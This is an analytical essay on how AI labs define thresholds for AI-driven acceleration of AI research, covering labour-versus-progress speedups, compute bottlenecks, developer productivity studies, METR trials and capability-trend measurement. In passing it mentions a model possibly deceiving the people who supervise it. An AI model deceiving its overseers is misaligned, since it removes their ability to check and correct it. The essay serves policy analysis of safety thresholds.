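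It can be hard to tell when safety work has fallen behind. A laboratory knows it isn't ready if it can't finish a test, but it may pass every test on its list and still have overlooked a danger. According to thezvi, the November essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't. A law based on readiness would need an answer to the second question, because the duty to stop would depend on someone noticing the problem.

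## Does faster research labour mean faster AI progress?

A threshold can refer to how much AI speeds up research work or to how much it speeds up the improvement of AI. The research labour speedup is how many times more research work people and AI do together than people would do without AI. The overall progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve, counting compute, data and algorithms as well as labour. OpenAI defines its High threshold in terms of labour, as the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Anthropic defines its threshold as a doubling of the rate of progress, and warns in its policy that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

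The difference between faster research labour and faster overall progress is large enough to determine whether a company has crossed a threshold. Doubling research labour at the example laboratory might raise the overall pace of progress by only about a fifth. On less favourable assumptions, even unlimited labour wouldn't double the pace.

### Levels defined by labour

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, prefers to describe AI systems by the labour speedup they provide. His "3× AI" helps a company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees work three times faster would. The baseline is employees who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. He assumes that the company has had some time, such as six months, to fit the AI into its work, and that it can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries.

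His reason is that a level defined this way depends mostly on the AI. Suppose two laboratories use the same model, but one has plenty of chips for experiments and the other has few. The model will speed up progress more at the first, so it could meet a threshold based on progress there but not at the second. People who disagree about how much a shortage of compute slows research would also disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold, even if they agreed about what it could do. The number of chips available for experiments hardly matters for many questions about misalignment, such as whether a model could deceive the people who supervise it.

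Greenblatt says that a fivefold speedup in labour needn't make research five times as fast. He expects compute to hold research back more with each further doubling of labour.

He adds a separate level for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything a person can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. An earlier version required the AI to cost half as much as the experts. He dropped this because once AI can replace experts, their wages should fall and the price of compute should rise until employers have no reason to prefer either. AI might then never meet the requirement, however capable it was. Any cost limit in a full-automation threshold has this problem if the company applies it at market prices, which is another point in favour of Anthropic's generous factor of 5.

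A critic objected that AI does some research work that employees never did. Developers train reasoning models partly by having other AI systems generate data and grade answers. A company whose staff worked at double speed, but had no AI to do this, might not have been able to build reasoning models. Read literally, the definition could therefore count the fairly weak models used in that training as better than 2× AIs, which nobody intended.

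Greenblatt responded by restricting the definition to work that employees would typically do. But the restricted definition can miss real acceleration. An AI might be mediocre at ordinary research tasks and fall short of 2×, yet be so good at mass-producing the simulated tasks that models train on that AI progress speeds up dramatically anyway. The critic thought this unlikely in the near future. One possible fix is to accept either a doubling of the labour that people would typically do or an overall pace more than 1.5 times as fast.

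The definition was attractive because it was independent of compute, and the repair removes some of that independence. The change is probably still worthwhile in a safety threshold, because the danger comes from the speed of progress. A labour level describes a model well, but a developer that wants to know how much time it has left must also work out how much of the extra labour turns into progress.

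### Converting labour into progress

Half of the example laboratory's progress comes from software. If AI doesn't affect the supply of chips, then

overall speedup = (1 + *s*) / 2

where *s* is the speedup in software progress.

To get from software to labour, we need to know how much faster software improves when more people or AI systems work on it. Ten times as many researchers won't find improvements ten times as fast, because they will duplicate some of each other's work and because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose that the pace of software progress grows as the square root of labour:

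*s* = √*L*

where *L* is the labour speedup. The laboratory then needs nine times its ordinary labour to triple its software progress and so double its overall pace.

| Overall speedup | Software speedup needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.4× | 2× |
| 1.5× | 2× | 4× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |
| 5× | 9× | 81× |

The first row is the case Anthropic warns about, in which researchers become twice as productive but the laboratory gets only about 20% faster. The second row shows that AI could meet the first half of the proposed repair to Greenblatt's definition by doubling ordinary labour, but would have to quadruple that labour, or help in some other way, to meet the second half. The last row is OpenAI's Critical threshold.

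These figures don't depend much on how progress is split between software and compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 2.5× for pre-training at the largest scale to 10× for the whole development process. If compute still grows 3× a year, a laboratory needs about ten times the labour to double its overall pace at the low end of that range, and about six times at the high end.

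The square root matters much more. If software progress grew as labour to the power of 0.8, four times the labour would be enough to triple it. With a power of 0.3, the laboratory would need 39 times. The right exponent depends partly on whether the extra labour comes from more researchers or faster ones. Nine times as many researchers would get in each other's way, but researchers who each worked three times as fast wouldn't need extra coordination. Greenblatt defines the speedup in terms of faster employees, so a 3× AI in his sense might double the laboratory's overall pace if nothing else slowed the work. A company that reports a labour speedup should therefore specify whether it means more workers or faster ones.

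Progress also depends on which problems the labour goes into. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may help much more with some parts of model training than with others. If the low-level code that runs on the chips achieves half its possible efficiency, even perfect code can only double it. At the example laboratory, a doubling is worth about 0.6 of a unit. If AI achieved all of it in one year on top of ordinary progress, progress that year would look 1.3 times as fast as usual, then return to its ordinary rate the next year. They call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as with code of this kind, and least where it takes many, as with new model designs.

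Even sustained software progress may not improve every capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that affect the wider economy. Progress could accelerate only in the narrow abilities, for example because the broad ones need data that nobody has. An index of aggregate capabilities would then show a smaller speedup than a measure of algorithmic efficiency.

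### A ceiling on what labour can do

Under the square-root rule, enough labour can produce any speedup. That can't be right if ideas need testing and tests need chips. Economists call two inputs complements when each is of limited use without more of the other, and substitutes when plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A simple formula for strong complements is

*Y* = (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*K*)⁻¹

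where *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is experimental compute, each as a multiple of its ordinary level. With compute at its ordinary level (*K* = 1), twice the labour makes software progress 1.33 times as fast, nine times the labour makes it 1.8 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 1.98 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/*L* shrinks to nothing and

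*Y* = 1 / 0.5 = 2

so software progress can at most double. The example laboratory's overall pace can then rise only to (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 times its old level. No amount of labour would meet Anthropic's 2× threshold, even if the labour came from millions of superhuman researchers. The laboratory would also approach Davidson's warning sign, a doubled software pace, without ever reaching it. In such a world, Anthropic's criterion of replacing its whole research staff would still work, and so would a threshold based on labour.

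The ceiling may be lower still, because AI researchers also need chips to run. If running them took half the chips that the laboratory would otherwise use for experiments, *K* would fall to 0.5 and the ceiling to 1, so even unlimited AI labour would not speed up the laboratory.

Giving labour and compute equal weight in the formula amounts to assuming that the laboratory now has about the right mix of the two. The ceiling would be higher for a laboratory with more compute than its staff can use well, because it would gain more from extra labour. With weights of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, software progress could become up to five times as fast and overall progress up to three times as fast.

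The formula also fixes how strongly the two inputs depend on each other. In the general version,

*Y* = (0.5*L*^ρ + 0.5*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

the number ρ sets this. The formula for strong complements is the case ρ = −1. As ρ approaches 0, the general version turns into the square-root rule, this time because of compute rather than duplicated work. Many economists instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how readily a company replaces one input with the other when their relative price changes. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

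| ρ | σ | Highest software speedup | Highest overall speedup | Labour needed to double overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× | Impossible |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4× | 2.5× | 42× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7× | 3.3× | 22× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 16.5× | 12× |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit | 9× |

At the example laboratory, labour can double the overall pace if σ is above about 0.61, and can make it five times as fast if σ is above about 0.76. People discussing compute bottlenecks usually ask whether σ is above or below 1 because they want to know whether progress could keep accelerating without limit. A 2× threshold requires much less than unlimited acceleration, so labour might well meet it even if compute ruled out that kind of growth.

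### How far labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that what companies buy when prices change shows how easily they can replace one input with another. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably substitutes.

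In their first model, which counts raw compute, σ is 2.58. At that value, labour and compute are good substitutes, and the example laboratory would need only about six times its ordinary labour to double its overall pace. The second model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs, on the theory that small experiments don't reveal what will work at full scale. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

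The models give different results because frontier training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training run becomes a hundred times as big. An experiment at 1% of the largest run's size then costs ten times as much. In the first model, companies bought much more compute as its price fell. The second model treats them as buying experiments sized relative to the largest run, which they kept doing as those experiments became more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

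The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training compute in every year, which was OpenAI's ratio in 2024 according to a press report. They also used total headcount instead of the number of researchers, estimated some wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and had to guess which chips companies were using.

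The assumed ratio is a particular problem for the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run never changes, yet that number is one of the inputs whose effect the model is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the one-third estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error of the same factor everywhere wouldn't affect σ, because the method relies on changes over time, but σ could be far off if the true ratio changed.

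The first model's estimate depends somewhat more on its assumptions than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they report similar results each time. Its σ fell from 2.58 to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements, though it is only about one standard error below 1. The drop from 2.58 to 0.89 is crucial for an argument about runaway growth. It matters less for a 2× threshold, because it raises the labour needed only from six times to about 11 times. The second model's estimate of roughly zero would put the threshold out of reach.

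Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note, instead starts from economists' estimates for other industries, where ρ runs from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, the maximum speed of software progress would be between about 2 and 100 times the current speed. Labour can't meet a 2× threshold at the low end of that range but easily can at the high end.

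He then argued that compute limits AI research less than these estimates suggest, and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

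Davidson's most persuasive point is his answer to the theory behind Whitfill and Wu's second model. Over the ten years before he wrote, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it didn't. Researchers seem to have learned enough from smaller experiments. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

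Davidson's claim that researchers could adapt quickly is more speculative. Long-run estimates of ρ in other industries are closer to 0 than short-run ones, perhaps because companies gradually reorganise to use whatever they have most of. He suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise this way in days or weeks. But testing a new way of doing research might require the same limited supply of chips, and he doesn't rule out compute becoming a serious constraint early on.

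Research from 2026 hasn't settled whether faster research labour means faster AI progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether compute would limit progress. Its authors include OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might get better at it, but nobody knows how much better. Long training runs are another limit, since they can take three months or more no matter how many researchers there are.

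Chan and colleagues argue that more labour could matter a great deal, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. It surely would, but that would be so even with strong complements, and a laboratory can suffer badly from losing researchers and still gain little from adding them. In the formula with ρ = −1, a tenth of the labour reduces software progress to 18% of its ordinary pace, while ten times the labour raises it to only 182%.

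Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on experimental compute, by research area and over time, and how much they spend on running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the second kind of spending. Some models leave out shortages of experimental compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, treats tasks within research as complements but leaves these shortages to future work.

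The acceleration at Anthropic gives a rough check on the formula with ρ = −1 and equal weights. If METR's estimate is right, the company's software progress has sped up by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, which is more than the formula allows from labour alone. Either the formula underestimates the effect of labour, or something else contributed, such as faster growth in experimental compute. A company that knows its own spending on experiments could find out which.

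### When more code doesn't mean more software

Compute is only one of the things that can limit the gains from extra labour. Ordinary software companies don't need huge experiments to write a program, but AI tools have increased their activity much more than their finished output.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier, matched on activity over the previous 12 weeks. Using the earlier year avoided comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI too. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. With all three, output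 rose as follows:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

AI appears to have made developers 17 times as productive when output is measured in lines of code, but only 30% more productive when it is measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. With equal weights on the two, that would limit the gain at a single stage to 1.26×, however much AI produced.

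They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products rose overall, but total use of new products in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the additional products were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

The study has limits. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so adopters may have differed from other developers. However, Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were already speeding up before they adopted them, and also tested their method on coding tools without AI. Most of the data comes from public projects, which leaves out software that companies write for their own use, such as an AI laboratory's research code.

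*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed each month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to account for trends that affected everyone.

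The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. But some of the rise was a company-wide trend that the researchers couldn't attribute to each developer's use of AI, and their main estimate of AI's effect is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more.

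The developers don't seem to have gamed the target, since their pull requests got larger, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. But He and colleagues say none of their checks shows how much the additional code was worth. They also regard the company as a nearly ideal case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. The effect of adopting AI was only 12% in code from before 2022, and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer code. Frontier laboratories often rewrite much of their code, so the higher figure may apply better to them.

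The company's problem was code review, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring, but the rate of undone changes doesn't include defects that nobody had noticed yet.

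These results are a reason for an AI laboratory not to measure acceleration by code, pull requests or agents' working hours, but they don't show that a laboratory would lose the same share of the gain. It can benefit from a better training method without millions of customers having to discover it, and it can often test an improvement automatically. But those tests require compute, which hardly matters to the typical developer on GitHub.

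A shortage of reviewers can also end more quickly than a shortage of chips. The software company overcame its reviewer shortage within months by letting AI do most of the reviewing. If a laboratory did the same, improvements waiting for human review could arrive almost at once, and its overall pace of progress might jump even though its models were no better at writing code. A shortage of chips would ease only as new chips arrived or as researchers learned to do more with small experiments.

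## How much of the progress is due to AI?

A laboratory can measure how fast its models improve, but not how fast they would have improved if its staff had worked without AI. Measuring that would require a second laboratory that didn't use AI but was otherwise identical. The second laboratory's rate of progress is the counterfactual baseline, and any claim about how much AI has sped up research depends on an estimate of it.

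Comparing this year with an earlier one doesn't show how much of the progress is due to AI, because much else changes in between. In one year, a company may hire hundreds of people, double its chips and adopt a new way of training models. If its pace of research rises by half, AI may have caused the whole rise or none of it. AI may also have contributed more than the whole rise, if the company would otherwise have slowed down.

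"Without AI" is also ambiguous. If a company switched off its AI tools tomorrow, it would have too few engineers, and they would be out of practice at writing code by hand. A company that had never had such tools would have hired more engineers and kept them in practice, so it would make faster progress. The estimate of AI's contribution is therefore larger if we imagine the tools disappearing overnight. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions", which could mean either.

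### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* set the threshold at the point where a model could make AI advance as far in 12 months as it had in 24 at the 2018–2024 pace. This definition used a past period as its baseline and accounted for AI's role only by requiring that a model be able to produce this speedup.

Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or merely that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page in April that it meant capabilities and reworded the threshold to make that clear.

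The new wording also changed the baseline. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic compared the pace of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, instead of the pace in 2018–2024. Anthropic describes the April updates on its policy page as leaving the substance largely alone, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog. The changelog is more accurate, because a company can look up its past pace but has to estimate a counterfactual one, and the same laboratory can meet the threshold under one baseline but not the other.

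In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the counterfactual comparison, added a historical one, and tightened the condition about the future.

| Version | The pace must be double | AI's role | If the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | The pace of 2018–2024 | A model could cause the doubling | No condition |
| 3.1, April | The rate expected without significant AI help | Plausibly a substantial cause | It "could lead" to greater acceleration |
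| 3.4, July | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate observed without such help | Plausibly a substantial cause | It "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration |

Under the July change, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it estimates that progress would be dramatically slower still without advanced AI tools. This case had come up in discussion, and Anthropic excluded it because the threshold is supposed to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a steady pace doesn't look like that.

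### A laboratory that doesn't speed up

The example laboratory ordinarily grows its effective compute 9× a year, or two units of progress. Suppose a chip shortage stops its training compute from growing, so all progress has to come from better algorithms. The algorithms would still become 3× as efficient each year without AI, but with AI they become 9× as efficient, so the laboratory advances as fast as it did before the shortage.

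against the counterfactual: 2 units / 1 unit = 2

against history: 2 units / 2 units = 1

This laboratory met the threshold under a literal reading of the April wording, even though nothing had accelerated. The July wording requires a doubling by both comparisons, so the laboratory no longer meets it.

The main argument for the July wording is that safety researchers and regulators still have as much time between this laboratory's models as they ever had. Anthropic adds that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

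The counterfactual comparison also exaggerates AI's contribution when progress would otherwise be slow. Here AI adds one unit a year. If the laboratory got its chips back and AI still added one unit, it would make three units a year with AI and two without, a ratio of 1.5. So the ratio of 2 is due as much to the shortage as to the AI. If progress would stop altogether without AI, even a tiny contribution from AI would count as an infinite speedup.

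On the other hand, the balance between AI and the shortage is a coincidence, and there is no reason for it to last. Suppose the part of progress that doesn't depend on AI halves every year while AI's part doubles. If each part starts at one unit, the laboratory's pace goes from 2 units to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 after one year and 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 after two. The pace rises by only a quarter in the first year but has more than doubled by the end of the second, and for most of that time the trend would have seemed fairly normal to the company. Anthropic can also count acceleration it expects, so it could act earlier, but to make that forecast it would have to separate the two parts.

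The shortage might also end suddenly, and the laboratory's growth would then jump from 9× to 27× a year once it installed the chips. On a logarithmic scale, that is still less than a doubling, but it is a large change to face without warning. Davidson's warning sign would have appeared before the jump, because it refers only to software progress, which had already doubled during the shortage.

If a laboratory gets half its progress from AI, its staff may understand less and less about how its models are developed, even if the pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers at least part of this problem.

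On balance, the July wording seems right for a threshold about speed. The counterfactual ratio is still worth publishing as an early warning, because it shows how much faster progress could get if the current constraints were removed.

### When money causes the acceleration

Conversely, a laboratory can speed up without any help from AI. Suppose investors pay for the example laboratory's compute to grow 27× a year instead of 3×. Its algorithms still improve 3× a year, so its effective compute grows 81× and it makes four units of progress instead of two. This is double its historical pace but no faster than the counterfactual, because the laboratory would have made the same four units without AI.

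Anthropic excludes this case. Besides the counterfactual comparison, its policy requires that the doubling not come from other factors, such as more staff, more compute or higher general productivity. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, the company said it was worried about a feedback loop in which AI development accelerates AI development, and wanted the threshold to trigger early in such a loop. A threshold based only on overall pace would also trigger when a company hired more people.

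Acceleration funded by investors is hard to sustain because their money tends to run out. To keep up 27× annual growth for two years, the laboratory would need 729 times its original compute, compared with 9 times under its old plan. An AI that improves its successors isn't limited by investors' money in this way, although it does need chips. Still, a regulator with half as much time to prepare for the next model has the same problem whether investors or AI caused the acceleration. A threshold relative to safety readiness would count acceleration caused by investors, which is a point in its favour.

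AI can also increase spending on compute indirectly, through a slower feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue and the company spends it on chips. Under Anthropic's wording, the result seems to count as an increase in compute and therefore not as an effect of automation.

Mixed cases are probably more common than pure ones. Suppose compute grows 9× a year and algorithms, thanks to AI, also improve 9× a year. The laboratory again makes four units, and AI accounts for half of the increase. Without AI it would have made three units, so AI has sped it up only 1.3-fold, even though many people would call half of the increase substantial.

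| Case | With AI | Without AI | Against history | Against the counterfactual | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pace, AI offsets a chip shortage | 9× | 3× | 1× | 2× | Met | Not met |
| Extra compute only | 81× | 81× | 2× | 1× | Not met | Not met |
| Extra compute and AI in equal parts | 81× | 27× | 2× | 1.3× | Not met | Not met |
| AI only | 81× | 9× | 2× | 2× | Met | Met |

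Oddly, a laboratory can make the threshold harder to reach by spending more on chips. In the mixed case, the rate of progress without AI is three units, so the laboratory would have to reach six, which would require AI to quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress. With ordinary growth in compute, AI would only have to triple it.

### Which years count as normal

A company can look up the historical pace of progress, but the result of the comparison depends on which years it chooses. Anthropic used 2018–2024 in its February wording and now uses its fastest extended period without significant help from AI. OpenAI uses 2024, and Google refers to "historical rates".

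The choice matters because the pace changed a lot during those years. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The models of early 2024 could do very little AI research, so AI assistance can explain little of this speedup. A more likely cause is a change of method, since developers were starting to train reasoning models, and OpenAI previewed o1 that September. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes the irony that the faster trend began when people were saying pre-training had hit a wall.

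METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also 1.9 times the earlier pace, and METR attributed most of that speedup to AI. Accelerations of the same size can therefore have very different causes, so a near-doubling alone is not evidence that AI is responsible.

The next table shows how much the baseline matters. The pace is set to 1 before April 2024 and 1.9 afterwards. The figures are based on the assumptions that AI contributed little to either pace and that the earlier pace goes back to 2018, which is a guess. Every row uses a multiple of 2 so that the baselines can be compared, although OpenAI's actual multiple is 5.

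| Baseline | Baseline pace | Pace at a doubling | Further speedup needed after April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to early 2024 | 1 | 2 | 5% |
| Calendar year 2024 | 1.7 | 3.4 | about 80% |
| Fastest extended period without AI help | 1.9 | 3.8 | 100% |
| "Historical rates" | anything from 1 to 1.9 | 2 to 3.8 | 5% to 100% |

With the oldest baseline, a company that just kept up with the post-April trend would almost reach the threshold, and a slightly better year than usual would push it past. This is a good reason for Anthropic's switch to the fastest period. Google's wording lets it choose any of these baselines after seeing the results.

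Anthropic's present baseline has its own weakness, because finding the fastest period without significant AI help requires the company to decide when that help became significant, which is the kind of question the baseline was meant to answer. If AI barely mattered until mid-2025, the fast trend that began in 2024 counts as part of the baseline. If AI already mattered in 2024, only the slower period before it qualifies, and the same laboratory needs barely half the pace to reach the threshold. The problem will probably get worse, because most tests from the years without AI help are too easy for new models, which makes it harder each year to measure old and new models on one scale.

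### Trials that take AI away

Researchers can observe the counterfactual directly by studying single tasks instead of whole laboratories. In METR's trials, experienced open-source developers describe each task they plan to do on their own projects, and METR then randomly allows or forbids the use of AI for it. The developers record how long each task takes. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average time between tasks with and without AI shows the effect of AI.

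In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, and the developers had greatly overestimated how much it would help them. That result is now out of date, because the trial used the tools of early 2025, and agents such as Claude Code became much more common among such developers over the rest of that year. But the trial is still a strong reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

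METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The developers typically had 10 years' experience, and they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
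| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If tasks take 18% less time, a developer can do about 22% more of them. That would be a big change from the first trial. But both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help and wanting to keep using AI. Another compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

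Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These are the tasks on which AI helps most. One participant avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and five hours on each of the other two, for a total of 14 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of four hours out of 80 and report 5% instead of 14%.

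Several smaller problems made the times hard to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. Some chose different kinds of task because they had AI, or produced more tests and documentation with it, and comparing times doesn't account for either change.

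METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimate was probably a lower bound, but that the data was only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

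An AI company could in principle run such a trial on its own staff. It would have the same trouble finding volunteers, given how much OpenAI's researchers said they would give up to keep their coding agents. The teams without AI would also keep using code and results from the teams with it, so comparing them wouldn't show how the company would do if nobody had AI. The trial would also measure how fast people work rather than how fast models improve.

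### What staff report

Because trials are so difficult, companies survey their employees instead. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×.

METR's first trial gives reason to doubt such figures. In a thread that wunan shared on LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk had already suspected that Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 were inflated. He also complained that the company had provided very little evidence against an imminent dramatic acceleration. These points are in some tension, because if employees overestimate their speedup, it is easier to rule out that the true speedup has reached a low threshold for concern. But they can both be right, since an unreliable survey can't rule out much either way.

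Even if the 4× figure is accurate, it measures labour rather than progress. Anthropic estimated that this uplift less than doubled the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take an uplift of about 40×. The example laboratory would also need about 40× if its software progress grows as labour to the power of 0.3, the most pessimistic exponent considered earlier. A 4× uplift would then speed up overall progress only about 1.3-fold.

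METR's October estimate provides a rough check. If Anthropic's conversion was right and AI caused the whole 1.9-fold speedup, Anthropic's researchers would have had to be about 30 times as productive as without AI. That is hard to believe, because only six months earlier they reported being four times as productive. Perhaps the conversion was too pessimistic, or factors other than AI contributed more to the speedup than METR thought.

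### What the trend shows

The remaining method starts from the models themselves. Since April 2026, Anthropic has tracked its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and about 300 models. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale with a statistical technique called item response theory. In a common form of it,

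expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the technique works from any subset of the tests, Anthropic can compare models that never took all the same ones.

The company then fits two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time, one up to a chosen breakpoint and one after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the rate of progress has doubled. With Mythos Preview as the latest model, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was the breakpoint.

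That range sounds like strong evidence of a doubling, but a single jump could produce most of it. In its documentation for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the old trend, which had risen 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months early. If every model up to the breakpoint was on the old trend and only the last one was above it, then

slope ratio = 1 + *j* / (*r* × *t*)

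where *j* is the size of the jump, *r* is the old yearly rise, and *t* is the time in years since the breakpoint. With a breakpoint two months before the new model, the ratio is 3.6. With a breakpoint six months before, it is 1.9. The jump is the same in both cases, and only later models can show whether it was the start of a faster trend.

A company can make a single jump in many ways, such as by having a good idea or putting an unusual amount of compute into one model. If the example laboratory trained a model with five times the planned compute, it would gain almost nine months of ordinary progress at once, but it couldn't repeat this with every model.

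Outsiders weren't even sure there had been a jump. According to Todd, outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend in Epoch's public index. *How Good is Mythos?*, an online analysis, finds the model a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. It finds a lead of about three months on one coding test, though the model may have memorised some of the answers. On cybersecurity tests, the same analysis puts the model at most a few weeks ahead. Epoch AI combined about 15 such tests, mostly of how well models exploit security flaws, and put it about seven months ahead. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and it had few tests hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

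### Why Anthropic didn't credit AI with the jump

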